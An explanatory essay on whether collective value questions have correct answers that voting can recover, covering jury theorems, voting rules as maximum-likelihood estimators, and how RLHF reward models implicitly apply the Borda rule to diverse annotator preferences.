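# Do collective value questions have a correct answer that voting can recover?

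## Two ways to read a vote

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' votes, preferences or judgements into one collective result. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began it in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form around 1950. The theory offers two different reasons for accepting the result of a vote. One is that the voting rule treated everybody fairly. The other is that the result is probably right, because each ballot carries a little information about an answer that existed before anyone voted. "Probably right" has a clear meaning when a jury votes on whether the defendant committed the crime, but a much less clear one when people vote on whether the law should permit abortion, or on how much a society should sacrifice for future generations. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct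 answers, and if they have none, voting cannot find them.

In *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, the philosopher Thomas Mulligan illustrates the difference with two small groups. In the first, friends are deciding where to go to dinner, and each prefers a different restaurant. No restaurant is the correct one, so none of the friends is mistaken. They owe each other a procedure that gives everyone's wishes due weight.

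Now suppose three doctors must choose between two treatment plans for a dying patient, and exactly one plan will save the patient's life. The doctors disagree too, but they all want to save the patient, and which plan is right doesn't depend on what they decide. A good procedure here is one that finds the right plan. In Mulligan's example, two of the doctors are residents who each have a 70% chance of picking it, and the third is a specialist with an 85% chance. If their errors are independent, the best rule gives each doctor a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that doctor's chance of being right. Each resident's weight is about 0.85, and the specialist's is about 1.73. The residents' combined weight is less than the specialist's, so the best rule always picks the specialist's plan.

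Letting the specialist decide alone gains very little. On the same numbers, a simple majority of the three finds the right plan 84.7% of the time, against 85% for the specialist. But Mulligan's point holds even though the margin is small. A resident who complained that her vote counted for nothing would be asking to give the patient a slightly worse chance, and she has no claim to that. By contrast, if one of the friends chose the restaurant every week, the others would have a good complaint, even if he were the most reliable judge of where they want to eat.

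Mulligan calls the friends' problem "social choice" and the doctors' problem "collective decision-making", but warns that other writers use these terms differently. Social choice theory usually covers both, so it is safer to speak of a preference reading and a judgement reading of a vote. On the preference reading, voters express what they want and make no claim that could be mistaken. On the judgement reading, they report their beliefs about what is correct, which can be false.

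### The same ballots under the same rule

How a group votes does not show which reading applies. A profile is the full list of ballots, one for each voter, and an aggregation rule takes a profile and returns one collective result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* stresses that a rule in this sense is only a mapping, which one could write out as a table listing every possible profile and its result. Such a table would not show what the voters meant by their ballots.

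*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) works through an example with three voters and two options, a and b. Two voters rank a above b and one ranks b above a, so majority rule selects a. Why should the group accept this result?

A theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952 gives an answer in the spirit of the friends. With two options and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that always names a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never turns a winner into a loser because somebody moved it up their ballot. These conditions concern how the rule treats people and options and how it responds to support, and none of them refers to truth.

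An answer in the spirit of the doctors needs two more ingredients. It needs a correct outcome, meaning an answer that is right independently of the vote held to find it. It also needs a noise model, which says how likely each possible ballot is, given the correct outcome. Suppose that one of the two options really is better, and that each voter independently picks the better one with probability 2/3. If a is better, the chance of seeing exactly these three ballots is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27. If b is better, it is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/27. The ballots are twice as probable if a is correct, so a is the best estimate. If a and b were equally likely to be correct before the vote, the probability that a is correct is now 2/3. (Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns what happens as more voters join, builds on the same calculation.)

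The profile, the rule and the winner are the same on both readings, and only the justification differs. The difference matters to the voter who lost. On the preference reading, she has learned that she is in a minority, which gives her no reason to change what she wants. On the judgement reading, the others' ballots are evidence that she is wrong, and if she accepts the noise model, she should now give her own view only a one-in-three chance of being correct.

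The judgement reading also depends more on its assumptions about voters. If the noise model instead has each voter picking the better option only one time in three, the same ballots become evidence for b, and majority rule returns the worse estimate. May's argument still holds because it doesn't assume that voters are competent. Anyone who defends a vote as an estimate therefore has to say what it estimates and why the voters are good at estimating it. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the "main metaphysical assumption" of results in this family.

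Fairness is also harder to secure with three or more options. Arrow's impossibility theorem, the standard result of the preference tradition, concerns rules that accept any rankings from voters and always return a complete and consistent ranking for the group. Arrow proved that with at least three options, if such a rule respects every unanimous preference and ranks any two options solely by how voters rank those two, it makes one voter a dictator.

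Arrow's theorem applies to the doctors as well as the friends. It covers rankings of any kind, including, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, rankings of hypotheses by how credible they are. The judgement reading changes how much we should mind breaking one of the theorem's conditions. For example, one condition requires the group's ranking of a and b to ignore where voters put c. But if where a doctor puts c is evidence of how well she understands a and b, we have good reason to use that information in a rule meant to find the truth.

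### What a vote on a moral question could be about

Whether a moral question has a correct answer is a matter for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true. Four positions matter most here, and a referendum on legalising euthanasia can illustrate all of them.

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. For a realist, the referendum is about one of those facts, and a whole electorate can be wrong about it.

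Expressivism is the view that value judgements express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts. On this view, a Yes vote expresses the voter's support for permitting euthanasia, and the count shows how many people share that attitude.

Constructivism is the view that a moral claim is correct because a suitable procedure or standpoint would yield it, for example because people would agree to it under fair conditions. The referendum is then about what that procedure would yield, and a voter can be wrong about this.

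Conventionalism is the view that a community's prevailing values and norms determine what is correct for it. On this view, a voter is answering a question about her own society, so the correct answer to the same question can be Yes in one country and No in another.

Realists are not the only ones who can adopt the judgement reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorems need only some correctness fact that does not depend on the voting process. A constructivist can supply one if the construction took place in society before the vote, but if the vote itself does the constructing, there is nothing for it to estimate. Conventionalism also meets this test, since the norms that prevail in a country on the morning of a referendum are a fact that voters can get right or wrong. Expressivism is harder to fit, because on its face it leaves nothing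 for voters to be mistaken about.

The judgement reading requires both that a correct outcome exists and that voters can track it. In *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, Schamberger (2023) sees little reason to think that, if realism is true, voters would on average identify the morally correct alternative more than half the time.

### The library and the ballet

Another of Mulligan's cases shows that a question can move from being a matter of taste, like dinner, to being a matter of fact, like medicine. A city has set aside $10 million for culture, and its residents disagree about whether to renovate the public libraries or found a ballet company. At first this seems to be a matter of taste. Then an alderman says everyone agrees that a taste for ballet and a taste for books are equally legitimate, so arguing about tastes won't settle the disagreement. He proposes that they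 work out which project would make the city happier and choose that one.

If the residents accept this goal, their dispute has an answer, because one of the two projects would produce more total welfare, and a resident can be wrong about which. The residents have agreed to vote on a different question, though their tastes haven't changed.

A fair count of tastes can miss the answer to the new question, as Mulligan observes. In an invented example, 60 residents prefer the library and would each gain one unit of happiness from it, while 40 prefer the ballet and would each gain two. A majority vote on tastes selects the library, which produces 60 units, although the ballet would have produced 80. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits the result to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, majority rule maximises total utility when every voter has the same amount at stake. When stakes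 differ, weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake maximises total utility. In the example, this weighting gives the library 60 and the ballet 80, so the ballet wins.

This last calculation finds the correct outcome, yet no resident had to hold any belief about total welfare. Each one stated a taste, and a suitable rule used the tastes as data. So a question can have a correct outcome without the ballots being judgements about it, and the judgement reading requires both a correct outcome and ballots that judge it. Suppose a resident loves books but thinks the ballet would do the city more good. She votes for the ballet if she is answering the alderman, and for the library if she is stating her taste. If half the city votes on judgement and half on taste, the total is neither a fair count of tastes nor a clean estimate of welfare. The encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems suggests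 that in politics this sort of ambiguity is often a worse problem than missing facts. In a presidential election, for instance, the question could be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences.

Mulligan thinks voters don't have to agree on much before a dispute becomes a search for an answer. People who disagree about rights, liberty and welfare can still agree that the just policy should win, and he thinks even a goal this thin is enough. But "justice" probably can't serve as a shared goal in the way "total welfare" did for the alderman. Total welfare is at least roughly measurable, and two residents who disagree about it can say what evidence would settle the matter. Two people who agree only on the word "justice" may still disagree about all the values that define it. Mulligan replies that a dispute over what justice requires itself has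 a right answer. He may be right, but he is assuming what someone who favours the preference reading of moral votes denies.

The alderman may also have changed the subject. Value pluralism is the view that there are several genuine values, with no common measure to settle every conflict between them. Mulligan, who accepts this view, borrows an example from the philosopher Sterling Lamprecht in which a military commander must choose between protecting the cathedral at Chartres and saving the lives of some of his soldiers. A pluralist holds that both goods are real and that there is no correct choice. Mulligan allows that the choice between the library and the ballet may be a small case of the same kind. If so, the alderman's question has an answer, but that answer doesn't resolve the residents' original disagreement.

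Pluralism also raises a difficulty for the preference reading in such cases. On that reading, people usually defend voting rules as fair, but fairness is itself another value. If there is no common measure for ranking the cathedral against the soldiers, it is unclear why a fair vote among the commander's officers should take priority over both. Mulligan suggests that fair treatment might have a value of a different order from the goods in dispute, but he leaves the point open.

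Votes on values are hard to classify because they resemble both of the groups that Mulligan began with. Like the friends, the voters want different things, and no test will show afterwards who was right. But they also argue, give reasons and accuse each other of error, as the doctors do, and Mulligan holds that in most political disputes the parties believe, if only implicitly, in an objective standard. The ballot looks the same whether voters are stating what they want or reporting on something they could be wrong about, so it can't settle which they are doing.

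## Voting rules as estimates of a correct outcome

If the judgement reading is right about a vote, one option is correct and each ballot reports a voter's belief about which one it is. Choosing a winner is then a statistical problem of estimating the correct option, and a voting rule can be good or bad at this for reasons unrelated to fairness. Mathematicians know a good deal about which rules are good at it. But their theorems assume that a correct outcome exists and that voters' errors follow a given noise model, and the choice of noise model often decides which option wins.

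### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest of these results is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two options. Each voter has the same probability p, called competence, of picking the correct option, and the theorem requires p to be above one half. It also requires the ballots to be independent given the correct outcome, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Finally, voters must be sincere, meaning that each votes for the option she believes is correct. Under these conditions, a majority is at least as likely to be right as any single voter. Its chance of being right never falls when two more voters join, and it approaches certainty as the electorate grows.

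A majority of n voters is right whenever at least (n + 1)/2 of them are right. The probability that exactly h voters are right is C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h voters out of n. Adding this up for every h from (n + 1)/2 to n gives the majority's accuracy. If each voter is right with probability p = 0.55, barely better than a coin toss, the majority is right 57.5% of the time with three voters, 84.4% with 101, and 99.3% with 601.

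The proof in Grossi's lecture notes shows where the gain in accuracy comes from. When two voters join a group of n, their ballots can change the result only if the group had split by a single vote. They correct the result if the wrong option was ahead and both newcomers are right, and they make it wrong if the right option was ahead and both are wrong. The gain is the probability of the first event minus that of the second, which equals (2p − 1) × C(n, (n + 1)/2) × (p(1 − p))^((n + 1)/2). Going from three voters to five at p = 0.55 adds only 1.8 percentage points, and each further pair adds slightly less than the last, but these small gains add up over hundreds of voters.

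When p is below one half, the factor 2p − 1 is negative, and each extra pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At p = 0.45, a majority of 101 voters is right only 15.6% of the time, so letting any one member decide would be much more reliable. With 601 voters, the majority is right less than 1% of the time. The theorem therefore supports large electorates only if we can show that p is above one half, and philosophers dispute whether we can do so for moral questions.

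Independence matters too. Suppose 105 voters with a competence of 0.55 fall into five groups of 21, and everyone in a group copies its leader. The 105 ballots then reflect only five independent judgements, so the majority is right 59.3% of the time.

A story from ancient Rome in Grossi's notes shows what can happen when voters aren't sincere. A consul had died, perhaps killed by his freedmen, and the Senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute them. In Grossi's version, 102 senators thought acquittal was best, 101 favoured banishment, and 100 favoured execution. Pliny, who was presiding and wanted an acquittal, called for a single vote among the three options, which acquittal would have won if everyone had voted sincerely. But the 100 senators who favoured execution liked acquittal least, so they voted for banishment, and banishment won. Anyone who took the ballots as evidence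 of the senators' judgments would have concluded that 201 of them thought banishment was best, when only 101 did.

### Weighting the voters

Majority rule gives the best estimate when all voters are equally competent. When they differ, the best rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), as in the case of the three doctors. Mulligan credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and to Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983). The doctors' case also shows why the weights take this form. Suppose the specialist, with p = 0.85, recommends plan a, and the two residents, with p = 0.70, recommend plan b. If a is correct, the probability of these recommendations is 0.85 × 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.0765. If b is correct, it is 0.15 × 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.0735. The recommendations are slightly more probable if a is correct, so a is the better estimate. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second equals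 the specialist's weight minus the sum of the residents' weights.

This is a very weak estimate. If both plans were equally likely to work beforehand, the specialist's plan now has a 51% chance of being the right one. If her competence were 84% instead of 85%, the residents would outweigh her, and few hospitals could measure a doctor's competence that precisely.

The same formula gives a negative weight to voters who do worse than a coin toss. At p = 0.45 the weight is about −0.2, so the best rule counts such a voter's ballot as evidence for the other option, which makes statistical sense but would be alarming in an election.

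Competence may also depend on what a voter has had the chance to observe. Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, study a model in which each option has a true quality and each voter sees some noisy samples of it. The voting rule uses how many samples of each option a voter saw, but not how they turned out. In one case, voters compare two options with equally noisy samples and report how much better one seems than the other. A voter who saw c₁ samples of one option and c₂ of the other then gets a weight proportional to c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂). By this formula, someone who tried each option ten times gets a weight of 5, while someone who tried one 18 times and the other twice gets 1.8, though both saw twenty samples. In Pitis and Zhang's experiments, rules that used this kind of information outperformed simpler ones.

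Pitis and Zhang add that in national elections this approach raises concerns about fairness and may be inappropriate. Those concerns are hard to explain if the only aim of an election is to get the answer right. Accuracy does support counting everyone equally when a rule has only the ballots to go on, as Pitis and Zhang note, but this argument fails once somebody learns which voters are better informed. Anyone who still insists on equal votes at that point values something besides accuracy in an election.

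### Three or more options

With three or more options, voters submit rankings, and there are many ways to count them. Condorcet extended his model to this case. He assumed that before anyone votes, every ranking is equally likely to be correct, and that each voter puts any two options in the right order with probability p, which is above one half. He also assumed that each of a voter's comparisons is independent of her other comparisons and of everyone else's.

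Grossi points out that these assumptions conflict with Condorcet's further assumption that each voter submits a consistent ranking. A voter who makes three independent comparisons may put A above B, B above C, and C above A. The chance of a circular ballot like this is p(1 − p), or about a quarter at p = 0.55. Grossi follows the economist Peyton Young in keeping the independence assumption and allowing circular ballots.

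Under this model, a ballot that agrees with the correct ranking on k pairs of options and disagrees on d pairs has probability p^k × (1 − p)^d. Since the ballots are independent, the probability of the whole profile is the product of these probabilities, which depends only on the total number of agreements. The most likely ranking is therefore the one that agrees with the ballots on the most pairwise comparisons. Condorcet worked out this rule for three options and Young for any number. It is now known as the Kemeny rule, after John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959.

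The Kemeny rule gives an answer even when majority preferences form a cycle. In an example that Grossi takes from Young, 60 voters rank three options. They cast 23 ballots for ABC (A first, B second, C third), 17 for BCA, 10 for CAB, 8 for CBA and 2 for BAC. A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25, so no ranking can agree with all three majorities. The Kemeny rule chooses BCA, which matches the two largest majorities and agrees with the voters on 104 of their 180 pairwise comparisons, more than any other ranking. Finding the best ranking becomes difficult as the number of options grows. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* describes the task as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

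### Five ballots and two winners

A smaller profile shows how much the estimate depends on the noise model. Three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A has three of the five first places and beats each rival by three votes to two. All five voters put B above C. Each voter compares three pairs, which makes 15 comparisons in all. The six possible rankings agree with these comparisons as follows.

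| Ranking | Comparisons it agrees with |
|---|---|
| ABC | 11 |
| BAC | 10 |
| BCA | 9 |
| ACB | 6 |
| CAB | 5 |
| CBA | 4 |

The likeliest ranking is ABC, whatever value of p above one half we choose, and it puts A first.

But suppose the group only wants to know which option is best. A is best if the correct ranking is either ABC or ACB, so we add the probabilities of those two rankings. Each additional agreement multiplies a ranking's probability by r = p/(1 − p). If all rankings are equally probable beforehand, the probability that A is best is proportional to r^11 + r^6. For B it is r^10 + r^9, and for C it is r^5 + r^4. A is more likely than B to be best when r³ is greater than r² + 1, which happens when p is above about 0.594. Below that, B is the most likely to be best.

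At p = 0.55, B has a 44% chance of being best and A has a 40% chance. At p = 0.70, A has a 62% chance and B has 37%. A comes first in the most likely ranking, ABC, but the only other ranking with A first puts C above B, and every voter ranks B above C. B comes first in two rankings that each fit the ballots nearly as well as ABC. When voters are unreliable, a ranking with one or two fewer agreements with the ballots is only slightly less likely, so B's two rankings together are more likely than A's. When voters are reliable, each missing agreement makes a ranking much less likely, so ABC is more likely than all the others combined.

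Condorcet had argued that an option that defeats every other by a majority is the most likely to be the best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that this is not always true, and that the Borda rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option. With three options, the Borda rule gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third. In the five-ballot profile, B scores 7, A scores 6 and C scores 2. The Borda winner is always the option most likely to be best when p is close enough to one half, but a different option can be most likely when p is near 1.

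The group therefore needs a value for p, the voters' competence, before it can name the option most likely to be best. The ballots alone can't supply that value, because they show only how far the voters agree with one another. The ranking ABC agrees with 11 of the 15 comparisons, which suggests that p is about 0.73 and that A is best, but only if we assume that the voters agree because they are tracking the truth. Five people with similar tastes would also agree on most comparisons.

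The choice of p matters less in a large electorate. If 3,000 voters cast the first ballot and 2,000 cast the second, the switch from B to A comes at p = 0.5001, so A is the option most likely to be best for almost any p above one half. But a large electorate does not help if the noise model has the wrong form. Condorcet's model gives voters the same chance of being right about every pair of options. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* (Drissi and Truchon, 2004) lets that chance rise with the distance between two options in the correct ranking. This seems more realistic, since it's usually easier to tell the best option from the worst than from the second best.

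Suppose voters are right 60% of the time about options next to each other in the correct ranking, and 70% of the time about options two places apart. The most likely ranking is now BAC, which makes the five ballots about 1.6 times as probable as ABC does. More ballots in the same proportions increase this ratio. With 5,000 ballots, a statistician using Condorcet's model with p = 0.6 would be almost certain that A is best, while one using the more realistic model would be almost certain that B is.

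With enough ballots, we can at least reject a bad noise model. Neither statistician's model could plausibly produce 5,000 ballots that all put B above C while only 60% put A above B. But if we rejected both models, we still wouldn't know which model to use instead, or whether a correct ranking exists.

### Which rules are estimates

The argument so far derives a voting rule from a noise model. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, started instead from existing voting rules and asked whether any noise model would justify them. In their terms, a maximum-likelihood rule is one that, under some noise model, always returns the outcome that makes the observed ballots most probable. They required the ballots to be independent given the correct outcome, and every voter to have the same pattern of errors. They also distinguished rules that estimate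 the correct winner from rules that estimate the whole correct ranking.

Every scoring rule qualifies on both counts. A scoring rule, such as the Borda rule, gives options points according to their positions on each ballot. We can build a noise model for it by making the probability of a ballot proportional to 2 raised to the number of points the ballot gives the correct winner. For the Borda rule with three options, a voter then puts the correct winner first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and third with 1/7. When we multiply the probabilities of all the ballots, the points add up in the exponent, so the option with the highest score is the most likely winner.

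The same method works for plurality, which gives one point for a first place and nothing for any other. A voter then ranks the correct winner first, second or third with probability 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 respectively. A voter who doesn't rank it first is therefore equally likely to rank it second or last, whereas in the Borda model such a voter is twice as likely to rank it second as last.

This small difference is enough to change the winner in the five-ballot profile. On the Borda model, the ballots are twice as probable if B is correct as if A is. On the plurality model, they are twice as probable if A is correct. To choose the more accurate rule, we therefore need to know how voters tend to go wrong. We can learn this from past votes when a question has a checkable answer, but in a referendum on euthanasia we have no known answer to compare the ballots with.

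Conitzer and Sandholm used a simple test to show that a rule does not qualify. If a rule elects the same winner from two separate profiles but a different winner from the combined ballots, it cannot be a maximum-likelihood rule for winners. The probability of the combined ballots is the product of the probabilities of the two profiles, so an option that makes each profile at least as probable as any rival does must do the same for the combined ballots.

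The single transferable vote fails this test. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. Conitzer and Sandholm's counterexample starts with 13 ballots:

- six rank B over A over C
- four rank A over B over C
- three rank C over A over B

C is eliminated first, its three ballots transfer to A, and A beats B by seven to six. A second set of 13 ballots is the same except that B and C swap places, so A wins again, this time against C. But when we combine all 26 ballots, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A is eliminated first.

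The single transferable vote does qualify as an estimate of the whole ranking. The counterexample no longer applies, because the two groups of 13 produce different rankings. But the noise model that justifies the rule is strange. It makes ballots that put the worst option first vastly less probable than other ballots, and how much less depends on the number of voters. Conitzer and Sandholm's results for the common rules are as follows.

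| Rule | How it works | Can estimate the winner | Can estimate the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, including plurality and Borda | Add up points for positions on the ballots | Yes | Yes |
| Single transferable vote | Eliminates the option with the fewest first places, round by round | No | Yes |
| Bucklin | Counts first places, then first and second places, and so on, until an option appears on more than half the ballots | No | No |
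| Copeland | Subtracts each option's head-to-head defeats from its victories | No | No |
| Maximin | Compares options by their worst head-to-head result | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts head-to-head results from the largest majority down, skipping any that would create a circle | No | No |

Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs elect the option that beats every rival head to head, if there is one. Condorcet thought such an option was the most likely to be correct, but none of these rules is a maximum-likelihood rule of either kind.

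If no pattern of independent, identically distributed errors would make a voting rule the best estimate of the correct outcome, that counts against using the rule to find one. Showing that some noise model would justify the rule is much weaker evidence in its favor, because that model may not be realistic. Conitzer and Sandholm left open how reasonable their noise models are.

Later work on approval voting shows how unreasonable such a model can be. In approval voting, a voter marks as many options as she likes, and each gets a full point. Other rules use the same ballots but give each marked option less when a voter marks many. Satisfaction approval voting divides one point equally among the marked options, and a form of quadratic voting gives each of them one point divided by the square root of their number. Nathan (2023), in *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting*, shows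 that all of these are maximum-likelihood rules. The noise model for ordinary approval voting makes sense. It assumes that voters consider the options one at a time and are more likely to approve the correct one than any other. Nathan finds no comparable account of voter behavior for the other rules. In one of Nathan's examples with three candidates, each of these three rules elects a different candidate from the same ballots.

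### Without independence, every rule qualifies

Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that if ballots need not be independent, every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood rule. For any given rule, their proof uses a noise model in which the only profiles that can occur are those from which the rule gets the correct answer. The rule's result is then always the maximum-likelihood estimate, because the model rules out every case in which it would be wrong.

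Grossi sets an exercise about the "odd rule", which chooses between two options, a and b, by selecting a if an odd number of voters support it and b otherwise. If ballots are independent, the rule fails Conitzer and Sandholm's test, because two ballots for a each elect a on their own but elect b together. However, the rule is never wrong under a model in which ballots are dependent. In this model, if a is correct, all profiles with an odd number of votes for a are equally probable and no others can occur, and if b is correct, the same holds for even numbers. In any group of two or more, each voter is then right exactly half the time, so a single ballot gives no information about which option is correct.

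This argument would not persuade anyone to adopt the odd rule, because there is no reason to believe its noise model. The noise models behind more respectable rules need independent support too. The mathematical case for the Borda rule as an estimate shows that the Borda winner is most likely to be correct if there is a correct outcome and voters err about it in a certain way, but it gives no reason to accept either condition.

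### The same rules without a correct outcome

We can also justify many of the same rules without mentioning a correct outcome. Nathan reports a theorem by Marcus Pivato that connects estimation with the total happiness of the voters. On the happiness side, we assume that each ballot reveals how much utility the voter would get from each option, and we choose the option with the highest total. According to the theorem, a rule maximises total utility for some way of reading utilities off ballots exactly when it is a maximum-likelihood rule for some noise model. (This needs the rule to treat all options alike. A rule that always picks A maximises total utility if every ballot means that the voter prefers A, but no noise model can make every possible ballot more probable under A than under B.)

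When ballots are independent, the likelihood of an outcome is the product of the probabilities of each ballot if that outcome is correct. Adding the logarithms of those probabilities ranks the outcomes in the same order. In the Borda model, the probabilities that a voter ranks the correct winner first, second and third are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers are 2, 1 and 0, which are the Borda points. The scores and the winner are the same whether we interpret the points as the evidence a ballot provides about the correct option or as the satisfaction a voter would get from her first, second and third choices.

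Voting rules can also be justified as compromises. Grossi shows that the Borda winner is the option that needs the fewest swaps between neighbouring options to reach the top of every ballot. In the five-ballot profile, B needs three swaps, A four and C eight. The Kemeny rule, which Young derived as an estimate of the correct ranking, similarly selects the ranking that needs the fewest swaps to become unanimous. For the five ballots this is ABC, which needs four. According to Young's *Optimal Voting Rules* (1995), Condorcet's optimal rule also follows from variations on Arrow's conditions, which, like May's conditions for majority rule, make no reference to truth.

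None of this counts against the judgement reading. A rule can be both a fair compromise and a good estimate, and when there is a correct outcome, it is useful to know which errors a rule can handle. But being able to write a voting rule as an estimate is no evidence that there is anything to estimate. Suppose Mulligan's friends rank three restaurants and choose by the Borda rule. If each friend puts the correct restaurant first with probability 4/7 and second with probability 2/7, the winner is the best estimate of the correct restaurant. That calculation is right even though there is no correct restaurant.

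## What the estimate returns when voters have different values

Developers of AI chatbots routinely run this kind of estimate on questions that may have no correct answer. They first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators, often paid workers, read a prompt and two possible answers and choose the answer they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a separate reward model to score any answer, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

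Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that these methods assume every answer has a true score, which annotators' choices reflect with some noise. This is the judgement reading. Even when annotators are choosing between two replies to a question about abortion, the training procedure treats their disagreement like that of the three doctors, who were all seeking the same thing and were sometimes mistaken.

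### One true score for each answer

The usual noise model is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer x a score r(x), and the probability that an annotator prefers x to y is

e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)).

How often annotators choose each answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. With no gap, they choose each answer half the time. With a gap of one point, they choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of three points, 95% of the time. Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood.

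The model treats all disagreement as error. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the fitted scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. On this account, A is slightly better and the other 40% misjudged a close call. But we would see the same choices if 60% of people strongly preferred A and 40% strongly preferred B.

The reward model can't distinguish these cases, because its input doesn't include who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include an annotator's identity, the instructions she was following and the day of the week.

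### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank the answers exactly as the Borda rule does. An answer's Borda score here is the share of annotators who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The theorem assumes that the data are unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that each answer can take any score.

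The proof is short. Take two answers y and z, and let P be the share of annotators who prefer y. Write d for the gap r(y) − r(z) and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) for the share that the model predicts. This pair contributes

−P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log(1 − σ(d))

to the quantity that the fit minimises. Its derivative with respect to r(y) is σ(d) − P, the predicted share minus the actual one. Since r(y) appears in every comparison involving y, these differences must add up to zero at the minimum. This is the first-order condition:

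sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of P(y preferred to z).

The right-hand side is y's Borda score multiplied by the number of other answers. So the fit matches each answer's average win rate, but its prediction for every individual comparison can be wrong as long as the errors for each answer cancel.

We still need to show that a higher Borda score means a higher fitted score. Counting each answer as tied with itself adds one half to both sides and makes the sum run over the same answers for every y. The left-hand side is then f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z. Every term increases with t, so f does too. One answer therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when its fitted score is higher.

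Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central equation to a paper on tournament results that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All four assumed that one set of true scores had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF. The equation helps us find the true scores if they exist, but it also has a solution when they don't, and that solution is a Borda ranking.

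Real reward models don't fully meet the theorem's conditions, because one network scores every answer and the scores can't be adjusted separately. The Borda rule always respects a unanimous preference, but Luise Ge and colleagues showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that a restricted reward model may not. In a toy example, scores can depend only on length, and three answers are one, two and ten lines long. Everyone likes the ten-line answer best and prefers the one-line answer to the two-line answer. The fitted model gives longer answers higher scores, since that explains two of the three comparisons, so it ranks the two-line answer above the one-line answer even though everyone prefers the reverse.

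### Two groups who make no mistakes

The five-ballot profile, treated earlier as noisy reports of one correct ranking, can also describe two groups of annotators who have different preferences and report them without error. Sixty percent prefer A, then B, then C, while the other 40% prefer B, then C, then A.

A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, so its Borda score is 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so it scores 0.7. C scores 0.2. The Borda rule picks B, although 60% of annotators prefer A. The Bradley-Terry model also picks B, as solving its first-order condition for these numbers shows.

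| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model underestimates support for A by 18 points against B and overestimates it by 18 points against C, so its average for A is right. But it wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A, and more data of the same kind would not correct this error.

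*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same profile, with colours for options, to argue that RLHF is defective because it ignores the majority. That conclusion doesn't follow from the example alone. B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40%, so someone who thinks a group should settle on what everyone can live with will be happy with B. The example does show that the fit favours broadly acceptable answers over answers with strong majority support, which the developers may never have chosen. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this could be one reason chatbots often sound like a "safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training.

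The 60% can also make A win by lying. If they claim to prefer C to B, the scores become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that, in general, annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences, because doing so can get them a result they prefer under the Borda rule.

### What a third answer can tell us

Without C, the only comparison left is between A and B, which A wins with 60%. Removing C therefore changes the winner from B to A, although nobody ranks C first and nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

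On the judgement reading, it makes sense to let C influence the result. Suppose nobody had compared A with B directly, but we knew everyone prefers B to C and only 60% prefer A to C. If all the annotators were trying to judge the same quality, this would be good evidence that B is better than A. Reward models depend heavily on such indirect evidence. When a chatbot writes new answers for every comparison, each answer appears in only one, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) note in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*.

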